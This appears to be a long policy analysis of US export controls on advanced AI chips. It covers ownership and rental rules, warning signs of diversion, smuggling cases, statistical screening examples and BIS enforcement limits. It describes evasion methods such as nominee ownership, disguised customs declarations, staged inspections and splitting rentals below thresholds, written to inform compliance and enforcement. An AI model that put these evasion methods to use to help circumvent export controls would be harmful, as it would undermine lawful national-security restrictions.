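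The value of such a statement depends on how thoroughly prosecutors have investigated. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the department had not formally investigated Huang before Blanche first cleared him in November, according to Raw Story's *Todd Blanche cleared Nvidia CEO without ever opening formal probe into him* (2026). Stanciuc's *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes* (2026) reports that the chair of the House China committee has called Huang not credible, but this is a politician's view of a witness and not evidence of a crime.

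Blanche's assurance also did not cover Megaspeed, which remains under criminal investigation. Two days after he spoke, prosecutors unsealed the charges against Shuwei Shao, who allegedly financed server purchases for Megaspeed and its customers.

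## Chinese-owned buyers and rented computing outside China

Megaspeed might have broken US law even if investigators found all its servers in Malaysia, depending on who owned the company when it bought them and, since November 2026, on who rents them. The rules on ownership and renting determine whether an intermediary with Chinese owners or customers is smuggling or trading lawfully. BIS restated or rewrote most of these rules in 2026.

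### The guidance of 31 May 2026

On 31 May 2026, BIS posted a notice confirming that the headquarters test still applied, so exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company even if it is outside China, for example in Malaysia. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the licence requirement also covers servers and other equipment containing the chips.

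The doubt about the requirement arose because part of it had moved within the regulations. BIS first put the requirement in a section on restricted end users. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips to another section, alongside its new worldwide licensing scheme. When BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule that May, it told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. An exporter could conclude that BIS had stopped enforcing the whole section, including the older requirement.

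BIS says that it had waived only what the AI Diffusion Rule added, so the requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers had applied all along. BIS is unlikely to have meant to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips freely in Malaysia. But BIS took a year to clarify this, and a company that sold to a Chinese subsidiary during that year could plausibly say it had misunderstood. That would be a better defence against a criminal charge, which requires a wilful violation, than against a civil penalty.

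BIS said genuine data-centre operators that otherwise follow the rules may keep using, storing and servicing the hardware "until further notice", and it did not order anyone to switch hardware off. It gave sellers no similar assurance and pointed readers to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations.

### How many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought

A news report carried by several sites, *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, said that advanced chips may have been reaching Chinese AI companies' foreign subsidiaries for almost a year. One unnamed chip industry source put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* credits the same estimate, also from a single source, to the South China Morning Post, so the two reports are probably not independent.

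Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, blamed BIS's failure to enforce some of its controls and called the result "a HUGE problem". BIS gave no figure in its guidance and does not accept that the requirement ever lapsed.

The estimate of 200,000 chips is possible but very large. At the $44,850 per GPU that Speedmatrix agreed to pay for GB300s, they would cost about $9 billion, more than three times Malaysia's record monthly GPU imports. The source may also have included chips that other companies bought and rented to Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware suggests that purchases by subsidiaries could explain a 366 per cent rise in chip shipments to Malaysia, but so could new data centres for American companies or stockpiling by cloud operators such as Megaspeed.

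If the estimate is right, these sales could involve about as many chips as the 466,000 that Epoch AI thinks smugglers took into China in 2024 and 2025. But unlike in those smuggling cases, the offence would be selling the chips to a Chinese-owned company without a licence, even if they were all in the data centres named on the paperwork.

### Companies half owned by listed companies

The headquarters test applies to every Chinese company, but only for advanced chips. BIS wrote a second ownership test, usually called the Affiliates Rule, for companies on the Entity List. It covers all goods subject to US export rules.

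Before that rule, a listing covered a company's branches in the same country but not a separately incorporated subsidiary. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) explains that a listed company could therefore set up a new foreign company to deceive exporters. BIS then had to find and list the new company too. The Affiliates Rule automatically applies the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies, separately or together.

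The law firm Baker McKenzie explains how BIS counts ownership through several layers, using an example with invented companies, one of which, Alpha, is on the Entity List.

| Company | Restricted owner and stake | Alpha's indirect share | Does the rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, a Singapore holding company | Alpha, 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Gamma, a Malaysian server buyer | Beta, 50% | 25% | Yes |
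| Delta, a Thai cloud operator | Gamma, 49% | 12.25% | No |

BIS applies the 50 per cent test separately at each level of ownership, rather than multiplying the stakes to find Alpha's indirect share. Beta is half owned by a listed company, so BIS treats it as restricted. Gamma is half owned by Beta, so it is restricted too. Delta is one percentage point below the threshold. If another listed company bought 1 per cent of Delta, the two stakes would add up to 50 per cent and the rule would apply. Kharon, which sells ownership screening, gives a similar example with stakes of 35 and 15 per cent.

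This method can produce odd results. If Alpha owned only 49 per cent of Beta, and Beta owned all of Gamma, neither Beta nor Gamma would be covered. Yet Alpha's indirect share of Gamma would be 49 per cent, almost twice its share in the table.

ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* explains that the rule also does not cover a company that a listed company controls but owns less than half of. Large minority stakes and shared directors are still warning signs, so Delta's suppliers would have to investigate further before selling to it. A seller that knows a listed company has a stake but cannot find out how large it is must resolve the question or apply for a licence. Sellers can also be liable for an unlicensed sale even if they did not know who the owners were.

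An ownership test can miss who controls a company. On paper, one Singaporean owned the whole Megaspeed group, but insiders told Caixin that a Chinese financier ran it. The rule also extends a listing only to subsidiaries. With the rule in force, listing Megaspeed would have covered its subsidiary Speedmatrix, but BIS would still have had to name Megaspeed's parent, Swiftdata, and its customer, Apex.

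### Why the ownership rule was not in force in December 2026

BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule six weeks after publishing it. According to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, the suspension followed talks between President Trump and Xi Jinping, after which China suspended new export restrictions on rare earths and permanent magnets.

In November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule until 10 January 2027. In December 2026, a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List was therefore still not subject to the list's restrictions unless BIS had named the subsidiary itself. On 9 November, China announced a two-month extension of its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension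 of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Whether the Affiliates Rule returns in January may depend more on trade talks than on evidence about diversion.

American companies have also objected to the rule. The US-China Business Council (USCBC, 2025) told BIS that ownership records are often incomplete or impossible to obtain, so companies were halting harmless trade, including in medical goods. It proposed penalising only sellers that knew about the ownership and protecting those that had made commercially reasonable checks. This would make ordinary trade easier, but it could protect a seller that accepted a convincing nominee owner without checking much further.

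The suspension has a limited effect on AI chips because the headquarters test already requires a licence for a listed Chinese company's wholly owned subsidiary abroad, whose ultimate parent is in China. The suspension leaves a wider gap for joint ventures like Gamma, whose ultimate parent may be unclear, and for ordinary server parts that the headquarters test does not cover.

### Renting from a data centre abroad

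Before November 2026, a server maker needed a licence to sell GPUs to ByteDance's subsidiary in Malaysia, but generally did not need one to sell them to an independent Malaysian cloud company that planned to rent them all to ByteDance. This difference gave independent cloud companies in Southeast Asia a large and mostly legal business.

The House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that ByteDance was using Aolani Cloud in this way. Aolani was deploying about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia in a project worth more than $2.5 billion, roughly 25 times the value of the hardware it had owned before. A customer as large as ByteDance would explain why a small company suddenly needed so many chips, but a compliance officer who saw only the order might suspect that Aolani was a pass-through buyer like Company-1.

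If Aolani imported 36,000 GPUs and all 36,000 are running in Malaysia, none of its hardware is unaccounted for. ByteDance could use a very large amount of restricted computing power even though nobody had diverted a chip to China. Inspectors could count every server, and the chips could report their locations, but neither check would show who was using the hardware.

The November rule made a tenant's identity relevant under export law once a data centre provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A B200 scores about 36,000, so 334 of them, or 42 eight-GPU servers, exceed the threshold. Aolani's reported project would be more than 100 times the threshold.

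A Chinese company can still rent smaller amounts without a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to work as one, so operators cannot avoid the limit simply by spreading a customer across several buildings. Two sites with 400 H100s each score about 6.3 million apiece. If they are linked, their combined total of 12.7 million exceeds the limit, but otherwise each apparently stays under it. Splitting GPUs between unconnected sites would seriously hinder training a large model, because the GPUs need to exchange data constantly. It would matter less for running a finished model for many separate users.

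BIS also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. ByteDance and Alibaba both run large ones. But the same GPUs can train a language model, and a cloud operator may know little about what its tenant is computing. BIS will have to decide what counts as evidence that a tenant is using the GPUs only for recommendations.

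Larger customers can continue with a licence, which BIS will consider case by case. That is more lenient than the presumption of denial it introduced in 2023 for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies. Operators that were already above the limit and keep serving those customers without a licence after the February 2027 deadline "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that expects to buy newer GPUs, but weaker for one that already has all the hardware it wants.

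Since November, a full data centre no longer shows that a cloud company is complying with US law, because the company can have every server in the right place and still be breaking the rules on renting.

### What Congress has proposed

BIS's main legal authority covers exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, so its new rule regulates computing rentals by controlling the chips used to provide them. When an operator abroad starts providing large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the servers have not moved. Operators may challenge that approach in court, especially if BIS applies it to chips they bought before November 2026.

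The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled hardware, and so give the policy a firmer legal basis. The bill would cover access through the internet or a cloud service when that access poses a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

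The Select Committee supported the bill in a report written before the November rule, and also wanted BIS to act under its existing powers. The committee proposed restricting how data centres abroad could use exported chips and limiting cloud providers inside the United States. The November rule covers the use of exported chips abroad. It does not appear to cover a data centre in Texas that rents GPUs to a Chinese customer, because nobody has exported the chips.

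Supporters of a complete ban argue that a Chinese company can train the same model whether it rents a GPU or owns it. Renting still leaves the United States with more control, because the operator can cut off a tenant, which is hard to do with a server in Shenzhen, and BIS can threaten the operator's future supply. Chinese customers' payments also support data centres outside China. But these advantages do little to stop a customer from using a model it has already trained and copied to China.

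### The licence requirement for five countries

BIS introduced the licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It can still change the rule and is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

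BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly blamed Commerce for the delay in listing Megaspeed, so the wording may reflect friction between the departments.

The best argument for the licence requirement is that it lets officials question a buyer before the servers ship. The two companies behind most of the diversion alleged in Epoch AI's cases, Company-1 and Megaspeed, are both in Southeast Asia, and BIS had no licence application to examine for most of their purchases. Under the new rule, Speedmatrix's supplier would have had to apply for a licence before shipping 17,544 GB300s to Malaysia. A buyer could still submit false leases, as Company-1 allegedly did to Super Micro's auditors, but misleading BIS in a licence application is itself an offence. The reason for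 including Brazil is less clear, since none of the main smuggling prosecutions involves a route through it.

Legitimate buyers will bear much of the cost. A Malaysian cloud company with Malaysian customers may have to wait for a licence while paying rent and interest, and a refusal could leave it with an empty data centre. The region's booming data-centre industry is at stake, according to CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that Singapore's government is reviewing the rule.

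The exemption for American-owned companies requires only a report from the seller and gives them an advantage over local competitors. It covers only the five-country requirement, so an American-owned data centre in Johor still needs a licence to provide Chinese companies with computing above the new limit.

An American headquarters is poor evidence of honesty on its own. Hao Global was a Texas company, and prosecutors accuse companies in Florida and California of similar smuggling. It is reasonable to trust a large American cloud company more than an unknown buyer, because the cloud company has more to lose and US authorities can reach it easily. But a smuggler could set up an American parent for a Malaysian subsidiary and try to use the exemption. The seller's report would give BIS a name to investigate, but the sale would not need BIS's approval first.

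Smugglers may also move to countries the rule doesn't cover. Taiwanese prosecutors say eight of the servers in the Keelung case reached China through Japan, and Liaw allegedly asked a broker to order more than 1,000 through a Japanese company. BIS can respond by adding countries to the rule, and it has threatened import restrictions and tighter export controls against governments that tolerate evasion. Each addition would require more honest buyers to apply for licences, and smugglers could still use any country BIS had left out.

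## Signs that purchases do not fit a company's business

On 13 May 2025, BIS published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which gives sellers eleven warning signs that a buyer might be diverting advanced AI chips and seven checks to make on new customers. The guidance came too late for much of the hardware in the two largest cases, because Megaspeed had nearly finished its rush of spring purchases and most of Company-1's $510 million of servers had allegedly left for China.

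### What BIS told sellers to look for

BIS warns about customers that give only a home address, operate from a virtual office, share premises with a blacklisted company or have almost no online presence. Another warning sign is a freight forwarder or logistics company named as the final recipient, since such companies rarely need large numbers of AI servers. Sellers should also be wary of a customer that will not say where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

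BIS also tells sellers to check what a customer bought before October 2022, when the controls began. The warning signs are that the customer had never received advanced chips by then, or that it had received some but its purchases later rose sharply. Almost every company that joined the AI boom fits one of these descriptions, so they can help a seller decide which customers to question but are not enough reason to refuse a sale.

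The sign most relevant to surplus hardware is a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers. BIS advises sellers to get this confirmation in writing and check it with a site visit or an independent auditor. It also wants sellers to look more closely at data centres of 10 megawatts or more, because a large site could train AI models for Chinese companies. Ten megawatts is enough for about 7,800 H100s, not counting the power needed for cooling. A company diverting chips is more likely to have too little power for its orders.

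Later rules have given some of these signs more legal weight. In May 2026, BIS restated its headquarters test, under which a sale to a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence, so sellers now have little excuse for treating such a parent as only a warning sign. The 2025 list also includes cloud operators that cannot rule out having users headquartered in China. Since November 2026, serving those users on a large scale has also required a licence.

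The eleven signs do not cover who pays for the hardware, whether it stays in crates, or whether the buyer turns inspectors away, all of which have mattered in the main cases.

### The cases side by side

In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with using their Californian company, ALX Solutions, to send AI chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. Epoch AI puts the quantity at about 1,600 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster, the complaint describes payments from companies that were not receiving the goods, customers with no apparent means of using them, and a failed BIS end-use check in Singapore.

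In the table, "admitted" means a guilty plea covers the point, "alleged" means prosecutors assert it, and "reported" means it comes from journalists, company records, officials or testimony. A dash means no evidence has been published, so the sign may still have been present.

| Sign | Janford | ALX | Hao Global | Earthmade | Singapore fraud case | Company-1 | Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
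| New or newly active company | – | Alleged | Reported | – | – | – | Reported |
| Unrelated trade | Alleged | – | – | – | – | – | Reported |
| Orders paid for with others' money | Alleged | Alleged | Admitted | Alleged | – | – | Reported |
| Hidden owner or controller | – | – | – | – | Alleged | – | Reported |
| Too little space or power | – | Alleged | – | – | – | Alleged | Reported |
| Hardware left in crates | – | – | – | – | – | Alleged | Reported |
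| Inspection refused, failed or staged | – | Alleged | – | – | – | Alleged | Reported |
| Repeated re-export | Alleged | Alleged | Admitted | Alleged | Reported, to Malaysia | Alleged | Alleged, in the Shao indictment |

Repeated re-export appears in every column, partly because prosecutors look for it. Megaspeed has all eight signs, but journalists and officials have also examined it far more closely than the others. The number of signs is a poor guide to guilt. Hao Global has three and has admitted smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and prosecutors have not charged it, although they allege in their indictment of Shuwei Shao that the company facilitates diversion to China. Earthmade has only two signs, and a manufacturer would have struggled to see either before its first sale.

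### Signs a seller can see before the sale

Anyone can look up a company's age in a public register. ALX's owners formed it 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips in that case. BIS suggests checking whether a customer incorporated after October 2022, but demand for AI computing grew rapidly soon afterwards, so many honest cloud companies are just as young. A smuggler can also use an older company. Hao Global dated from 2014 and Megaspeed from 2015, and a seller would have learned more by asking when each of them started buying GPUs.

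A buyer whose usual trade is unrelated to AI computing is just as easy to spot, but the mismatch can be innocent. Companies do change business, and some cryptocurrency miners have converted their sites to AI computing. A convincing website does little to show that a buyer is genuine. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes messages from the case in which three people allegedly used false buyers in Thailand. When Matthew Kelly mentioned another company's website, pitch decks and financial records, Tommy Shad English allegedly replied that he had faked such things weeks earlier. English had allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, but one company's compliance controls stopped the purchase. A later attempt to buy 500 servers also failed.

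A buyer's funds are harder for a seller to check. A company's accounts may reveal that it could not afford its orders, but companies usually file accounts months after the year they cover. The buyer's bank sees money arrive immediately, but the seller sees only the account that pays the invoice. Honest start-ups also spend money from lenders, parent companies or customers paying in advance, so it is more useful to ask whether the payer has a plausible reason to pay. Alibaba's subsidiary had one because it was renting the computing power, but it is harder to think of one for the Malaysian shipping companies that paid Earthmade.

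In 2023, when Megaspeed applied to become a customer, Nvidia could have asked how it was funded. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told House committees that the company's review "did not find any red flags", The Straits Times reports. A committee aide had just told him that Megaspeed had no reported revenue when it applied and had passed to an apparent shell company days earlier. Start-ups often lack revenue, and BIS had not yet published its list. But a company with no income that wants thousands of servers must have another source of money, and asking about it would probably have led Nvidia to Megaspeed's Chinese customers. By 2024 Megaspeed accounted for nearly 2 per cent of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales, according to the Office of Senator Cotton.

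Only insiders may know who really owns a company until police or journalists investigate. A register lists the legal shareholder, who may hold the shares for someone else. Investors also use holding companies and nominees for ordinary tax or privacy reasons. A company with an American address may still be foreign-owned. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) reports that one of the two companies changed its name after the United States blacklisted its Chinese parent.

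Nvidia apparently tightened its ownership checks in July 2026. Fusion Worldwide's *Nvidia Just Cut Half Its Asia AI Chip Buyers*, a supplier's blog post that cites the Financial Times and Reuters, describes a new "white list" that left out more than half of the Asian buyers Nvidia had approved. Before that, Nvidia had mainly asked where a shipment was going. A seller cannot always discover who really owns a customer, but it can hold an order until the customer provides evidence. A refusal to provide it is much easier to notice than a nominee owner.

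### Signs that appear after delivery

A site's landlord and electricity supplier know how much hardware it can run. Before shipping, the seller can ask to see the lease and confirm it with the landlord, but a shortage of data centre capacity may become obvious only as deliveries build up. The shortage can be innocent if a building is late or the buyer is a reseller, which doesn't need a data centre. According to Tom's Hardware, US officials noticed that Megaspeed's imports did not match the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed.

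Epoch AI also quotes Bloomberg's report that Nvidia catalogued servers and racks "across the sites" equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, some 50,000 fewer than the 136,000 Megaspeed imported. If that count came from inspections, the gap was in the machines Nvidia had located, not only in its sales records.

Someone has to visit the site to see whether hardware is still in crates. An honest operator may be waiting for power or cooling, so an inspector has to return a few months later to check whether the same servers are still crated.

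When a buyer refuses a site visit, the supplier or agency it turned away may be the only outsider who knows. Nvidia did not tell the US government when Megaspeed refused it access. Sharpe Research dates that refusal to October 2025, about five months after Megaspeed had made most of its purchases. An honest operator might refuse a visit because its landlord restricts access to protect other tenants, but it could offer another date or an independent auditor. Morrison Foerster recommends writing audit rights into contracts, and a buyer's refusal to accept them would warn the seller before any servers ship.

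Repeated re-export is visible mainly to customs services and freight companies, and each may see only one leg of the journey. The pattern appears only after several shipments have left. Regional distributors in Singapore and Malaysia routinely re-export goods, mostly legally, so investigators need to know what was shipped and who received it.

Lawful business can resemble diversion. A Chinese AI start-up rented computing from an Indonesian company with 32 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold about 2,300 GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware. A large order in Southeast Asia with a Chinese customer behind it could have looked like diversion, but the hardware was in Indonesia, and export-control lawyers told The Wall Street Journal that the arrangement complied with the rules at the time, PC Gamer reports. That number of GPUs now exceeds BIS's limit for Chinese-headquartered users, so the operator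 would need a licence to serve that customer with all of them.

### What trade and procurement records catch

C4ADS, the Washington research group that studied Megaspeed's owners, also found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs in public Southeast Asian trade data. The shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

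The 50 shipments had an average declared value of $268,000, close to the price of one eight-GPU server in the Earthmade and Megaspeed orders. If the declared values are accurate, the shipments held perhaps 400 GPUs in total. Their total declared value was about 0.3 per cent of Megaspeed's recorded imports.

C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) examined Chinese procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. It found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, enough for seven servers, for about 11.9 million renminbi ($1.7 million). The sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

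A state-owned telecommunications institute bought four A100s for a "communications management platform". Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, but had not yet awarded the contract. C4ADS found that buyers often included restricted GPUs in large orders covering many products, which makes the chips harder to notice.

These contracts are good evidence that restricted chips are available in China, but weaker evidence of recent smuggling. The A100 was legal to export to China until October 2022 and the A800 until autumn 2023, so some of the chips could be old stock. Serial numbers would help settle this, because the manufacturer should know when it sold each chip.

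C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly, so its search finds a small trader who writes "H100" on a customs form but misses a shipment described as something else. In the Hao Global case, the smuggling network allegedly declared GPUs as adapters. Company-1's servers allegedly left Southeast Asia in unmarked boxes. Megaspeed's imports into Malaysia were apparently lawful, so the company had little reason to disguise them and they appeared in the search, but the same search would miss a disguised shipment out of Malaysia.

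*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), a larger study, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. It found a similar mix of open and disguised purchases. Many notices named Nvidia products, but American chips were also frequently hidden inside server systems described as Chinese. A search for Nvidia's name would miss many of these hidden purchases.

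The small flows are still useful leads. In an earlier project with The New York Times, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and separately found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers marked as containing restricted chips and to ship similar hardware onward. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source research group, traced A100s from a company in Mumbai to several companies in Malaysia. It also identified a buyer in Chengdu but could not find the company. Investigators with legal powers could take such names to banks and freight companies.

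C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. This is reasonable, because a single order as large as Hao Global's with Lenovo would contain more GPUs than all the shipments and university purchases C4ADS found. But the records are not enough to estimate how much of the trade is missing, or to conclude that most smuggling is small.

### Why most flagged buyers may be honest

In an invented example, a server maker has 200 buyers, 10 of which are diverting hardware. It checks for one warning sign, such as payments from an unrelated company, that appears in 80 per cent of diverters and 15 per cent of honest buyers. On average, it will flag 8 diverters and 28.5 honest companies. Only about 22 per cent of the flagged companies are diverting hardware, because there are 19 times as many honest buyers as diverters.

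A second sign can help a great deal if it is independent of the first, meaning that honest companies with the first sign are no more likely than other honest companies to have the second, and likewise for diverters. If the second sign has the same error rates as the first, 6.4 diverters and about 4.3 honest companies will have both, and the share diverting among companies with both signs rises to 60 per cent.

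| Invented example | Diverting | Honest | Share diverting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All buyers | 10 | 190 | 5% |
| First sign present | 8 | 28.5 | 22% |
| Both signs, independent | 6.4 | 4.3 | 60% |
| Both signs, but half the honest companies with the first also have the second | 6.4 | 14.3 | 31% |

In practice, many signs are related. A young company, honest or not, is more likely to have no revenue, an empty office and a customer who pays its bills. The last row of the table accounts for this, and there the second sign raises the share only to 31 per cent. If the second sign adds no information beyond the first, the share stays at 22 per cent.

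A seller should look for warning signs that come from different records and have different innocent explanations. A strange payment and a shortage of electricity are stronger evidence together than a recent incorporation date and a lack of revenue, which could both simply mean that the company is new. Passing two checks can also be less reassuring than it seems, because a dishonest buyer may prepare for both. The people accused of producing false leases for Company-1 are also accused of managing its audits.

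If the server maker required both signs, it would miss 3.6 of the 10 diverters on average. It could instead question every company with at least one sign and stop shipments only to those with more evidence against them. Nvidia's decision to drop more than half of its approved Asian buyers was probably much less selective. Unless most of the dropped buyers were diverting chips or had Chinese parent companies, the decision must have excluded many companies that could lawfully buy the chips.

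Nobody knows the real share of buyers who divert hardware. CNAS (2025) extrapolates from known cases to estimate the number of chips smuggled, not the share of buyers who divert them. This share strongly affects how likely it is that a buyer showing these signs is a diverter. If only 2 of the 200 buyers were diverting, about 5 per cent of those with the first sign would be diverters, and even two independent signs would raise this only to 22 per cent.

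The example also gives every buyer equal weight, but two companies account for almost 90% of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's list. A seller that can visit only a few flagged customers should start with those that placed the largest orders.

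## Why enforcement against intermediary companies is hard

When investigators can't find all the servers a company has imported in its data centres, they have good reason to question the company, but they can't yet show a court where the missing servers went or who sent them. BIS can restrict the company's future purchases on weaker evidence than a court would require. But BIS needs another government's consent to inspect the company's hardware abroad, and a restricted company's customers may buy through another intermediary.

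### From a mismatch to a criminal case

Suppose customs records show that a Malaysian company imported 1,000 servers, but inspectors find only 600. To bring a criminal case over the other 400, American prosecutors would need delivery records and serial numbers to show that those machines had arrived. They would also have to show that the machines went to China, or to a user who needed a licence, and prove to a jury beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person took part and knew it was unlawful.

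Evidence that someone knowingly broke export rules usually comes from inside the scheme. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors have encrypted messages and a broker who has pleaded guilty. In the Hao Global case, Hsu had signed an acknowledgement of the export rules. The published evidence about Megaspeed consists mostly of trade records, contracts and inspections, which provide much more information about hardware than about anyone's intentions.

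The government has other options that require less proof.

| Action | What the government must show | Standard of proof | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal conviction | An unlicensed export, re-export or transfer, and a wilful breach of the rules | Beyond reasonable doubt | Prison, fines and forfeiture |
| Civil penalty | A violation, usually without proof of knowledge | More likely than not | A fine |
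| Entity List | Involvement in activity against US security or foreign policy interests, or a significant risk of it | Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts | A licence requirement for future shipments |
| Unverified List | BIS could not confirm that the company or its use of the goods was genuine | An end-use check that BIS could not complete satisfactorily | Extra paperwork and no licence exceptions |

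A shortfall of 400 servers, together with a false address or a suspicious payment, could justify adding a company to the Entity List long before it could support a conviction. The export regulations also allow BIS to list a company for obstructing an end-use check or giving inspectors false information. BIS can rely on classified intelligence that prosecutors might be unable to use in open court. It could therefore list Megaspeed without establishing where any of the missing GPUs had gone.

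Senators who criticised the delay over Megaspeed want Commerce to use the list sooner. The objection is that a company gets no hearing beforehand, and a listing can severely damage it within days, as when DayOne Data Centers cut ties with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Mistakes are also possible. According to a bill summarised by Congress.wiki, failed or inconclusive end-use checks can lead BIS to put people on watch lists wrongly.

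Another way to narrow the gap is to pay insiders for evidence. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would give whistleblowers a share of the fines resulting from their reports. Singapore's fraud case began with an anonymous tip, so the idea is plausible. But rewards would also attract weak or malicious tips, and BIS would need staff to sort them.

### BIS's budget and inspectors

BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked for more than twice as much money for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026.

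| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement posts | – | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 11 or 12 | 25 | 65 |
| Budget for all of BIS | – | $235 million | $450 million |

In fiscal 2026, BIS had $122 million to enforce every export control, about what the company in eastern China was prepared to pay for one order of 2,400 H100s. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* gives the enforcement budget for 2025, and Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027* gives the totals for the whole agency. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) gives the number of officers abroad as 12, while a summary of another bill on Congress.wiki gives 11.

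The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, up from more than 1,400 in 60 countries the year before, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Its dozen officers abroad carried out about 88 per cent of them, or roughly 135 each. That is more than two a week, alongside their other work. The checks also cover many other goods, from aircraft parts to machine tools, and the report does not give a separate figure for AI chips.

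Only 54 of the checks took place before shipment. BIS makes these checks when it is considering a licence application, and at the time most sales of advanced chips to Malaysia or Singapore did not need a licence. Now that they do, BIS can visit an applicant's data centre before the servers ship. This could prevent more diversion than a visit after shipment, but it will add to the officers' work.

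More money would not solve all of BIS's enforcement problems. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, yet it had no long-term plan for the staff it needed. Agents also depend on their superiors to let cases go ahead. According to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), insiders allege that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies impeded investigations, and one source said investigators had turned to the FBI. If the allegations are true, hiring 370 more people would help less than Kessler's request suggests. FDD, the Washington institute that called industry self-policing a failure, wants Congress to fund closer work between BIS and the FBI, which would at least give investigators another way to pursue cases.

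### Getting permission to inspect

BIS officers have no police powers in Malaysia or Singapore, and an American court order would not give them access to a warehouse in Johor. They need the host government's consent to carry out an end-use check, and they also need the company's consent unless local law compels it to cooperate. Singapore described the check at Megaspeed in June 2025 as voluntary.

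Asking a company to consent to an inspection also warns it that inspectors are coming. With three weeks' notice, it can borrow servers, or prepare replicas, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did. Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal background, argues in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections must be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear monitoring. This is sensible, but nuclear inspectors work under agreements that governments have already signed, and BIS would need similar standing permission.

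Washington has tried to get other governments to cooperate through threats and trade deals. BIS announced a policy in October 2022 that if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can start moving the company onto the Unverified List, and after another 60 days onto the Entity List. BIS also says that several recent trade agreements commit other countries to align with its controls and coordinate on enforcement. Threats are less useful against a government that does not object to a visit but does not want American agents operating freely on its territory. Singapore's talks with Washington over a mechanism for American enforcement may show how much access a friendly country will allow.

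BIS could also make inspection rights a condition of each export licence, so that a buyer agrees to inspections before it receives any hardware. The buyer could still refuse an inspection, but the refusal would be a clear violation, and BIS would not have to argue about whether it was suspicious. Host governments would have to accept the inspections, and the condition would not cover servers bought before licences were required.

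Once inside, inspectors can test a random sample of servers instead of every one. In a hypothetical example, a company presents 4,500 servers, of which 10 per cent are fake. Testing them all at five minutes each would take one person 375 hours. Testing 30 chosen at random would take two and a half hours and give about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one fake, because the chance that all 30 are real is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent. This calculation holds only if the inspector chooses which servers to test and sees all 4,500 at once, because the company could otherwise select real servers for testing or move them between sites overnight. If only 1 per cent of the servers are fake, the chance of finding one in a sample of 30 falls to 26 per cent.

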